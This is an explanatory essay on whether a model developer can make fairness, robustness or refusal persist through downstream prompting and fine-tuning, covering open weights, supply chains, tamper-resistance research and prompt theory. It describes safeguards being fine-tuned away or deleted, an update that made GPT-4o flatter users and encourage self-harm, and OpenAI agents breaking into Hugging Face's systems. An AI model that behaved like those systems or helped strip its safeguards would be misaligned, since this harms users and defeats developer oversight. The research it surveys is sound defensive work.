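# Constraining downstream uses of a general-purpose model its developer does not control

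## How a general-purpose model passes from its developer to its users

One organisation, the developer, trains a general-purpose AI model on a broad collection of text, images or other data, and other people then adapt it to their own tasks. The model the developer releases is the base model, and anyone else who adapts or uses it is a downstream party. Developers often want the model to have certain properties wherever it is used, such as treating groups of people fairly, not being fooled by slightly altered inputs, and refusing to help build a weapon. They may not be able to ensure this, because the downstream party picks the task, supplies the data and often changes the model itself, and the developer may never learn about any of it.

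Suppose a hospital and a lender each build a tool from the same language model. The hospital's triage tool reads a nurse's notes on a new arrival and sorts the patient into "urgent" or "can wait". The lender's loan screener reads an application and recommends approval or refusal. A task is a population of inputs together with the correct output for each, and the developer has seen neither organisation's task. The hospital's task consists of its patients' notes, each paired with whether the patient needed urgent care. The lender's consists of applications, each paired with whether the applicant would repay.

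### Pretraining and representations

The developer carries out the pretraining stage. It holds back pieces of the data and trains the model to predict them, such as the next word of a text or a word missing from the middle of a sentence. Because the held-back pieces are the correct answers, nobody has to label the data by hand, so the developer can use far more of it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it computes, to improve its predictions.

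To make a prediction, the model turns each input into a long list of numbers, a vector called the representation, and computes its answer from that. Nobody designs these numbers. Inputs that resemble each other in ways that help prediction tend to get similar vectors, so the vector for a note about chest pain is closer to the one for a note about tightness behind the breastbone than to the one for a note about a repeat prescription. Before deep learning, experts had to write such features by hand for each hard problem in language or vision, as Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*.

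This is why one base model can serve so many tasks. A hospital with three thousand labelled notes has too little data to teach a network English from scratch, but if the network already represents English well, the hospital can teach it which notes are urgent. The lender can do the same with its loan files.

### Four ways of adapting a base model

Adaptation is any step that fits the base model to a task. Prompting takes the least work. The hospital writes out its triage rules, perhaps with ten worked examples, and places them in front of each new note, and the model continues the text with a verdict. This doesn't change the model's weights. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it emerged in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion, although nobody had trained the model for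 it or expected it.

A linear head uses the model only as a source of representations. The lender runs its old applications through the frozen model, keeps the vectors, and trains a single linear layer on them. The layer computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and compares it with a cut-off. It has one weight per entry, so a vector of 4,000 numbers leaves about 4,000 weights to learn. If the developer has removed information from the vector, no linear head can recover it.

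Full fine-tuning removes that restriction. The lender continues training the model on its own files, and the training can change every weight. The lender ends up with a new model as large as the original, whose representations may differ from the developer's. The training can also change whatever the developer built into those representations, even if the lender doesn't intend it to.

Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, has much of the same effect but takes fewer computing resources. The downstream party leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. These fit in a small file, called an adapter, which its maker can share separately from the base model. One machine could then switch between the hospital's adapter and the lender's.

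### Open weights and hosted access

How the developer releases the model determines which of these routes a downstream party can take. With open weights, anyone may download the model's parameters and run or change them. A hosted model stays on the servers of the developer or another provider, and customers send their inputs there. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (UK AI Security Institute) draw much the same contrast.

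| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the inputs? | The host, as well as the customer who sends them | Only the downstream party, if it runs the model on its own machines |
| Who can change the weights? | The host; customers only through a fine-tuning service, if the host offers one | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can switch off external filters? | The host | Anyone who runs the model |
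| Who can withdraw the model? | The host, for all customers at once | Nobody; the developer can only stop offering new downloads |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights. Casper and colleagues count over 3 million downloads of that model a month. Halting downloads can still slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, but existing copies keep working.

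Hosting a model is less secure than it looks. In several experiments, researchers trained the safeguards out of a model through hosted providers' fine-tuning services. Customers can also lose access to a hosted model. In *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, Rai (2026) mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. A foreign hospital whose triage tool depended on that model would have had to replace it quickly.

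*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. Open weights appealed to members because they wanted privacy, reliability and room to experiment. They also wanted to get around restrictions that developers had built in, which is a problem for any developer that wants its restrictions to last. Enthusiasts' preferences are a poor guide to what a hospital wants, although a hospital would presumably also make privacy a high priority.

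Open models are widely used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) reports that about 1,500 leading open language models had been downloaded a total of 2.04 billion times by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because automated test systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves thousands of people may download it once. Among scientific papers that relied on a single family of models in 2026, 44.0% used an open-weight one, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

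Counts of derivatives, the models that people build from other models, measure adaptation more directly. In February 2026, 69% of the new fine-tunes and other adaptations that Lambert and Brand tracked were built on Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Totals vary with the counting rule. Hugging Face (2026), the main public site for sharing models, counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its August figure, which Constellation Research quotes, was 151,448, with 180 to 210 new derivatives appearing each day. Rai reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. On any of these counts, Alibaba could not examine what each adapter has done with its model.

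### The supply chain as a graph

In 2021, Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues around Stanford University wrote a report that already discussed the separation between the people who train a model and the people who use it. They coined the term "foundation model", for what this section calls a base model, to stress that such a model is unfinished. They divided its life into five stages (creating data, curating data, training, adaptation and deployment) and observed that a different organisation might carry out each. They worried most that a whole field was coming to depend on a handful of models, so that every adapted model would inherit the flaws of its base. They recommended that developers who see only the training stage test their models on a representative set of possible uses and publish the results, much as makers of metals and plastics publish data sheets.

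*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a directed graph, which fits the more complex arrangements that have since developed better than a line of five stages does. Each node is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another when somebody used the first to make the second. A model's parents are the nodes with arrows leading straight into it, and its ancestors are all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to it. The paper's example is an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, two unrelated hospitals supply patient data, and the app's maker fine-tunes the model on those data, so the app has three parents and at least four organisations behind it. The triage tool and the loan screener share an ancestor but have no arrow between them. A flaw in the base model can reach both, and the hospital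 that discovers it has no particular reason to tell the lender.

Control disperses along the graph because each organisation decides only the step that produces its own node. Hopkins and colleagues define control over a model as dispersed when there is some change to the model's ancestors that its owner cannot reverse by any change to the owner's own step. If the host updates the language model and the triage tool starts sending more patients to the waiting room, the hospital can rewrite its prompt or retrain its linear head, but there may be no prompt or head that restores the old behaviour. The developer has the reverse problem, because it chooses the base model's weights but not the operation that somebody later performs on them.

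Organisations make matters worse because they usually know little about their model's history beyond what it was directly built from. The records on which the hospital tests its tool might already have been part of the pretraining data, in which case the tool will look better in testing than it is. Fine-tuning also blends contributions from different sources, so it is hard to trace an error in the finished model to one contributor. Even information that firms deliberately pass along degrades. Suppose a lender has to explain its refusals and can only combine its own explanation with those of its suppliers. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, for one common type of explanation, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In their simulations, which used small networks and artificial data, the combined explanations also pointed applicants to a longer route to a different decision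 than a direct analysis of the whole system did.

The 2021 worry about inheritance also needs correcting, because Hopkins and colleagues show that fine-tuning can undo a fairness constraint in the base model, though this sets back the downstream party's other aims. Licences are not reliably inherited either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. Copyleft terms require anyone who passes on a modified version to keep it open. A statistical property of a model's behaviour is much more fragile than a licence, which anyone can copy unchanged.

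### Fairness and adversarial examples

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compares two definitions of fairness that recur in research on adapted models. Here, A is the group a person belongs to, Ŷ is the decision (1 if favourable), and Y is the true outcome, such as whether the person repays.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

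Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Suppose the lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. If it approves 65 from each, it satisfies parity. But even a lender with perfect foresight would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who will default. Hardt and colleagues criticize parity for this. They also repeat a criticism from earlier work, that a lender could select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy parity if it approved the same percentage of each.

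Equalized odds compares people whose true outcome is the same. It requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

which amounts to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Take the same 200 applicants. The lender approves 72 of the 80 good payers in the first group and 45 of the 50 in the second, which is 90% of each. It also approves 2 of the 20 future defaulters in the first group and 5 of the 50 in the second, 10% of each. Equalized odds holds. Parity does not, because the approvals come to 74 and 50.

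A large part of the appeal of equalized odds is that it always permits a perfectly accurate predictor. It also treats the recorded outcome as correct, which is harder to justify where the records reflect past discrimination. Hardt and colleagues concede that both definitions are limited because tests based only on decisions, groups and outcomes cannot distinguish some situations that people would judge differently.

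Equalized odds is hard for a developer to apply because it depends on Y, the outcome being predicted, which is undefined until somebody chooses a task. Hardt and colleagues propose adjusting the finished predictor, with different cut-offs for different groups if necessary. This requires records of who belonged to which group and who repaid, which the lender may have but the developer does not. Deleting group membership from the inputs is no substitute, since it can often be inferred from other features.

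An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small limit, to make the model get it wrong. Suppose the hospital's tool also takes in a scan, as 100 brightness values between 0 and 1. It computes a weighted sum in which every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and marks the patient urgent if the total is above zero. One patient's scan scores 0.5. An attacker who can shift each value by up to 0.06 shifts them all in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total drop of 100 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.6. The new score is −0.1, so the patient waits, though a doctor might see no difference between the two scans.

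Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker can make the worst alteration within the limit. If the tool classifies 95 of 100 unaltered scans correctly, and an attacker could make it misclassify 35 of those 95, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%.

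## What it means to bind a model's later uses

Binding a model's later uses means ensuring that a stated property, such as fairness or refusal of certain work, holds after every adaptation in a stated class that uses no more than a stated amount of resources. A developer that wants this is making a promise about models that other people haven't built yet, and whether it can keep the promise depends a great deal on the wording.

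### The definition

Take a base model, a set of tasks, a class of adaptations, a cost limit and a property. The developer has bound the property if both of these are true:

1. For every task in the set, and every adaptation in the class that costs no more than the limit, the adapted model has the property.
2. For every task the developer means to permit, some affordable adaptation works about as well as it would on an ordinary base model.

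For example, a developer might promise that no lender who spends under $10,000 training a linear head on its model will get a loan screener whose approval rates differ by more than five percentage points between two groups. Under the second condition, the developer cannot keep this promise by ruining the model. If the developer wants to block a task altogether, the property is that the adapted model scores below some threshold on that task.

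The promise gets harder to keep as the set of tasks grows. If the set contains only one lender's applications, the developer can build the screener itself and measure the approval rates. To cover every lender, including those that don't exist yet, the developer needs an argument about what all the tasks have in common. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out a similar definition for harmful training, assumes that the defender never sees the attacker's data. A defence built with one collection of toxic texts must therefore also work against a different collection, and preferably against other kinds of harmful text.

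The class of adaptations matters even more, because fine-tuning can change the model's representation, while a linear head can only use it as it is. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, no developer can make a refusal binding against unlimited fine-tuning, and one that releases open weights can only hope to make that fine-tuning expensive.

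This is why the definition limits the attacker's resources. The immunization paper distinguishes strong resistance, where the model never becomes harmful however long the attacker trains it, from weak resistance, where the attacker needs at least a certain number of training steps. Money is only one of the resources that matter. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) treats data and computing power separately, because an attacker may have plenty of chips but only a few hundred examples of the task. It also defines adaptation broadly, letting the attacker search a set of procedures for the one that works best.

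The immunization paper treats the ability to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. But it gives a good reason to require that ability. If the defence gets in the way of harmless projects, people with no bad intentions will start working out how to remove it.

### Defaults and inheritance

Many safeguards that sound binding are defaults, which hold until somebody changes them. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image. Users could remove the filter by deleting a few lines of code, and Henderson and colleagues cite a Reddit tutorial that promised to show how in five seconds. Defaults can still do a lot of good because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive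 to remove safeguards from an open-weight model.

Inheritance means that a property persists through adaptation even though no one promised it would. After a hospital fine-tunes a model on triage notes, the model may still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or it may lose that refusal, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards.

Inheritance and binding require different evidence. Suppose researchers examine 100 fine-tuned versions of a model and find that 95 still refuse. This is good evidence that refusal is usually inherited, but it also disproves any claim that refusal is bound if at least one of the other five came from an adaptation within the stated class and cost.

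### Three kinds of downstream party

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) considers three people who might receive a representation and make decisions with it. One wants to discriminate, one cares only about accuracy, and one wants to be fair while staying reasonably accurate. The same division works for properties other than fairness, where a party may be hostile, seek only accuracy, or want to comply.

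Against a hostile party, the developer must show that every adaptation within the limits has the property. A single counterexample disproves the claim, so testing can support it but rarely prove it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one way to make the case, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the capability misuse would require and supports this with tests on proxy tasks. The hostile party may still find an adaptation that the testers didn't try.

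A party that seeks only accuracy won't choose an adaptation because it lacks the property. The developer therefore only has to show that the most accurate adaptations have the property, and can ignore the strange ones that nobody would choose by accident. But Lechner and colleagues mention that a real lender learns from a limited sample of past loans, so it ends up with a screener close to the most accurate one rather than exactly that one. A useful guarantee also has to cover adaptations that are almost as accurate as the best.

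A party that wants to comply needs only one good adaptation. The developer can publish a recipe for it and show that the resulting model is accurate and has the property, each within a stated tolerance.

Lechner and colleagues prove that adding a feature to a representation never reduces the worst discrimination a hostile party can achieve, and never takes away a fair option from a party that wants one. A developer that removes every trace of group membership to stop a bigoted lender from discriminating may therefore deprive a fair-minded lender of the information it needs to equalize its error rates, unless that lender keeps its own records.

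*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between accidental misuse and motivated attackers. The paper's defence slows ordinary fine-tuning, but the paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore the original speed by enlarging the model in proportion. The defence therefore gives some protection against accidental misuse but much less against motivated attackers. A developer that reports only "resistance to fine-tuning" leaves out the most important detail, which is the kind of misuse the model resists.

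### Two limiting cases

Suppose the base model turns every input into the same vector. Any head trained on that vector gives everybody the same answer, so approval rates and error rates are equal across groups. Nobody can fool the tool by altering a scan or teach it a forbidden task. These properties hold against all three parties, whatever resources they have, as long as they work only from the vector. But the hospital can't use the vector to tell a heart attack from a repeat prescription either. For demographic parity, Lechner and colleagues prove that only a constant representation can provide a guarantee that covers every classifier and every population.

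At the other extreme, the cost limit is so high that the downstream party can do without the base model, either by training an equivalent or by downloading one that somebody else has released without the restriction. Henderson and colleagues therefore aim to make an attacker prefer starting from scratch. The immunization paper and Rosati and colleagues both exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. An attacker can also train a replacement on the original model's outputs. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image generators, excludes this attack because no defence in the weights could withstand it, even in principle.

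A binding therefore can't impose a higher cost on a user than the price of an equivalent model, and that price is falling. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, Andrej Karpathy could train a higher-scoring model in about three hours for $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026), so the price fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. At that rate, a $10,000 barrier would fall to $640 after three years. Larger models may not get cheaper as quickly, but an estimate of a barrier's cost is still of little use without a date.

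Often the attacker doesn't have to train anything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. If the company hosting the leading model stops customers from hacking with it, those customers may have an open-weight alternative of similar strength within a year.

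### A model with two bits

Between these extremes, a developer can try to remove exactly the information a forbidden task needs. Suppose every input contains two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The permitted task is to report a, and the forbidden task is to report whether a and b differ. The developer releases a representation that contains a but not b.

Any head trained on this representation can do the permitted task perfectly, but it is right only half the time on the forbidden task, no better than chance. The developer's binding holds however large the budget for training the head, and the model is still useful.

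It fails if the downstream party has b in its own files, because that party can combine b with the developer's a and answer every question correctly. Lechner and colleagues prove that fairness can fail in the same way, since two sets of features that each permit no unfair classifier alone can permit a completely unfair one together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that users can also put removed knowledge back into a language model through the prompt if the model is good at in-context learning. A developer may keep a virology manual out of the training data, but somebody who owns the manual can paste it in. Anyone who claims to have bound a model's later uses should therefore state what information the downstream party is allowed to bring.

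It also fails if the forbidden task needs only *a*. The developer could block that task only by removing *a*, which would also block the permitted task. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit for linear models in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. No representation lets a head learn a harmful task slowly and a permitted task quickly if the data for the two tasks vary most along the same directions, in the same order.

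The example also assumes that the downstream party works from the frozen representation. A party that has the original inputs and can fine-tune the model may be able to train it to compute b again. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the amount of information the developer removed doesn't determine how long this retraining takes.

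### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that misuse nearly always looks like the case in which the forbidden task needs only a. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on its context. A phishing email that urges someone to open an attachment before a deadline can be identical to a normal office email. The malicious part is the attachment.
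2. The model knows only what the user shows it, and an attacker can ask for the email without mentioning the attachment.
3. The model may therefore get the same request from a marketer and a criminal, with no way to tell them apart.
4. Refusing both would mean refusing to write emails, which is too high a price.

They conclude that defences against misuse must mostly sit outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous links. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where most questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary bioengineering, and to disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

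The criminal in the example doesn't fine-tune the model, trick it or break any safeguard, so even a perfect binding on the model's behaviour would make no difference. "Does no harm" can't be the property in the definition, because it isn't a fact about the adapted model. "Cannot write emails" could be, but it fails the second condition.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, a judgement about trade-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured has consented. They corrected the essay but added that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are wrong in any context.

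Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This reply is most persuasive for capabilities that are dangerous in nearly every context, or so dangerous in a few that the harm there far outweighs the benefit in the rest. Two examples with invented figures show why, assuming that in both the model cannot tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Suppose one email request in 1,000 is for phishing and costs a victim $500, while the other 999 save their senders $5 each. Refusing them all prevents $500 of harm but loses $4,995 of benefit. Now suppose one in 1,000 people who ask how to make a virus spread more easily would release it and cause $1 billion of damage, while the other 999 are researchers who would each lose $10,000 by being refused. Refusing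 them all prevents $1 billion of harm and costs just under $10 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably dispute the billion. They say that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it, and that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work. The disagreement depends mainly on marginal risk, which changes as models improve. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. It regards the open release of models with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk.

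It is hard to say which capabilities qualify. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of when models refuse to help people get around rules, offers a test of whether someone could use the knowledge in a helpful answer to do harm in a completely different setting. Knowledge of nerve agents meets this test, but so does knowledge of how to defeat locks or exploit software flaws, which locksmiths and security testers use in their jobs. Knowledge that could do harm in another setting isn't necessarily harmful in nearly every setting, and the reply works only if the knowledge is harmful nearly everywhere or the harm is very large.

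Hacking is a worse candidate for a binding restriction than the design of pathogens because both attackers and defenders use the capability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open-weight releases, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals.

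Other researchers take the argument from context further. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that nobody can make AI safe through the model's design alone, and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of industrial accidents, which can happen even when every component works as specified. They recount that Boeing cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the 737, Boeing didn't tell the pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal crashes followed. A base model that passes its developer's tests and is then used in a hospital's triage tool is in much the same position. But Kroll and colleagues also call fairness and robustness in the model necessary for responsible design, so they are arguing against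 relying on a binding alone.

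## How a prompt changes what a model does

For many customers of a hosted model, prompting is the only way to adapt it, so most bindings worth having must hold against prompts.

A prompt changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, but not its weights. If a hospital puts its triage rules before a nurse's note, the model computes different activations for every word of the note. The effect lasts only as long as the rules stay in the conversation, and the rules don't affect a lender using the same hosted model at the same time.

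### One transformer block with and without a prompt

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention part first mixes information between tokens. For each token, it scores the relevance of the tokens before it, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and sums the tokens' vectors in those proportions. A feed-forward part then works on each token separately, multiplying its vector by a weight matrix W and passing the result through further fixed steps.

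A prompt can therefore affect a later token only through attention. Let x be the last token of the nurse's note, and let C be the triage rules. Without the rules, attention produces a vector A(x), and with them it produces A(C, x). The difference, ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x), is everything the rules contribute to this token in this block.

Suppose A(x) = (1, 0), the rules add ΔA = (0, 1), and W is the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. The first step of the feed-forward part then gives (1, 0) without the rules and (1, 1) with them.

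Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked whether somebody could get the second result without the rules, by changing W instead. It takes four steps to find the change:

1. The new matrix, W + M, has to turn A(x) into what W makes of A(x) + ΔA. So (W + M)A(x) = W A(x) + W ΔA.
2. Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves M A(x) = W ΔA.
3. Many matrices satisfy this. In the example, M has to turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), which settles its first column and leaves the second free.
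4. The smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is ΔW = (W ΔA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖². Multiplying it by A(x) gives W ΔA, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels.

In the example, ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). This sum turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as the rules did.

The change, ΔW, has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it has 16 million entries, but two vectors of 4,000 numbers describe ΔW completely. The smallest LoRA adapter for that matrix has the same form. Researchers have also used rank-one changes to edit single facts in language models.

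Real transformers add each part's input back to its output, so an exact match also requires changing a second set of weights, the biases. Dherin and colleagues derived this change for a stack of blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and describes the blocks used in practice more accurately. Both teams tested the result on small models trained to fit linear functions, and Innocenti and Achour note that their analysis covers only one step of text generation.

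### Why the change does not last

Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because no computer carries it out. The model runs with its original weights but gives the output that the altered weights would have given.

The change also differs from token to token. Suppose another token has A(x′) = (0, 1), and the rules again add (0, 1). The correct result is then (0, 2), but the altered matrix from the example leaves (0, 1) unchanged, as if there were no rules. This token needs a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). In general, the formula does not change W's effect on any vector at right angles to A(x).

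A downstream party that wanted a lasting edit could only approximate it. Dherin and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer by fitting one fixed matrix to the changes that up to 100 queries required. The more queries they used, the better the matrix worked on queries it had not been fitted to. Their model was too small to show whether a hospital could write its triage rules into a large one this way.

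The formula shows that a prompt's effect has the form of a weight change. But because it holds for any prompt, including an irrelevant one, and for any weights, including random ones, it can't explain why the change so often helps with the task.

### Learning from the prompt or recalling a skill

One proposed explanation is that in-context learning is a hidden form of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on examples. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the partner of 3. A model that predicts y = wx and starts from w = 0 has an error gradient of −10 on these pairs. One step of size 0.1 moves w to 1, so the model answers 3, while a step of size 0.2 moves w to 2 and gives the right answer, 6.

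Following earlier work by von Oswald and colleagues, Dherin and colleagues prove that a transformer with a simplified kind of attention and hand-chosen weights can do this. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites evidence that transformers trained on many random problems of this kind learn to implement gradient descent, but stresses that they need particular weights to do so. When Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit changes with real fine-tuning on the same examples, the two reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions.

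The case is much weaker for ordinary language models. Dherin and colleagues can write the implicit changes as gradient steps for any transformer, but they concede that this is partly because any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way.

In a debate that Dherin and colleagues review, critics of the learning account argue that the examples in a prompt mostly help a model retrieve what it learned in pretraining. Min and colleagues replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that performance didn't fall sharply, which is hard to explain if the model was learning the task from those labels. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do learn from switched labels, so whether a model learns from the examples may depend on its size.

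In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt as evidence about which of the tasks in the pretraining data the model now faces. The model can adapt very quickly to a task that its training covered, but for some other tasks no prompt is good enough and somebody has to change the weights. If they are right, a developer's choice of pretraining data limits what a prompt can achieve, apart from knowledge that the user supplies in the prompt.

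### What a prefix cannot change

How much a prompt can do also depends on its form. A text prompt must consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary. A soft prompt replaces those tokens with vectors of any value, which the downstream party finds by training. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes a method that puts trained vectors, called a prefix, in front of the input at every layer and keeps the model's weights fixed. Any text prompt can be rewritten as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, so a text prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

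Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a limit on all three. Suppose an attention head, one of the units that make up the attention part, divides its attention between three words of a note in shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when there is no prefix. Adding a prefix can divert some of that attention, say half, which leaves 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second and six times as much as the third. No prefix can alter those ratios in that layer, because they depend only on the words and the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can alter the ratios freely.

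For a prefix with one vector, the head's output becomes

t′ = a v + (1 − a) t

where t is the output without the prefix, v is a fixed vector that the prefix determines, and a is the share of attention that the prefix takes. In the earlier notation, ΔA = a(v − t). The words of the note affect how far the output moves towards v, but v itself is the same for every note. A longer prefix offers more directions, though the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined made little use of them.

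In experiments on small transformers, one model had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning reached 0%. Another model was trained on four tasks without being told which to perform, so it picked the right one about a quarter of the time. A prefix of a single vector raised its accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix could combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy.

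The prefix failed when the task required a skill the model had not been trained on, such as counting how often each digit occurs, where it scored 1%. On a smaller model with the same training, LoRA reached 92% accuracy at counting, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%. The failure therefore wasn't simply due to having too few trainable parameters.

The limit is less strict in a deep model. A prefix changes the output of the first layer, which is the input of the second, so it can shift attention there. Petrov and colleagues show that this shift is still more restricted than the changes fine-tuning can make, but they mostly studied toy problems. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably and still performed badly. This suggests that fixed attention isn't the main reason prefix-tuning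 falls short in large models, though it doesn't contradict the formula for a single layer.

### A fixed model that a prompt can make do anything

Four months later, the same researchers proved what looks like the opposite in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024). They designed a single attention head that can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, as long as the inputs are vectors of length 1. The head's weights stay fixed, and the user selects the function by choosing the prefix.

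Each vector in the prefix stores a reference point and the function's value at that point. The head compares an input with all the reference points and returns an average of the stored values, giving nearby points more weight. Suppose the prefix stores the value 10 at a point identical to the input and 20 at a point at right angles to it. When the head's sharpness, λ, is 1, the identical point gets 73% of the weight and the output is 12.7. When λ is 5, that point gets over 99% and the output is 10.07. With enough points and enough sharpness, the average comes arbitrarily close to the function. For functions of a whole sequence of T inputs, Petrov and colleagues' construction requires T + 2 attention layers.

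The two results are compatible because the designed head gives the user's words almost no attention, so it doesn't need to redistribute attention among them. In the formula for t′, the share a is close to 1, so nearly all of the output comes from the prefix. The prefix now has a great many vectors, which store the new task as a table of answers. The input determines which vectors count most, so the output can vary with the input in any way the user likes.

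In their 2024 paper, Petrov and colleagues studied whether some model exists that a prefix can make do anything, and they chose the weights to suit the proof. Their 2023 paper was instead about what a prefix can make an already trained model do. They think it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce the weights that their result for whole sequences requires. *Ask, and it shall be given* similarly shows that one finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt, but this doesn't mean that a hospital's model is that transformer.

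More recent work slightly weakens this reassurance. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random weights can also approximate a broad class of functions given the right soft prompt, so specially designed weights are not essential. But their result concerns one layer and a prompt made of freely chosen vectors, which allows much more freedom than a text prompt.

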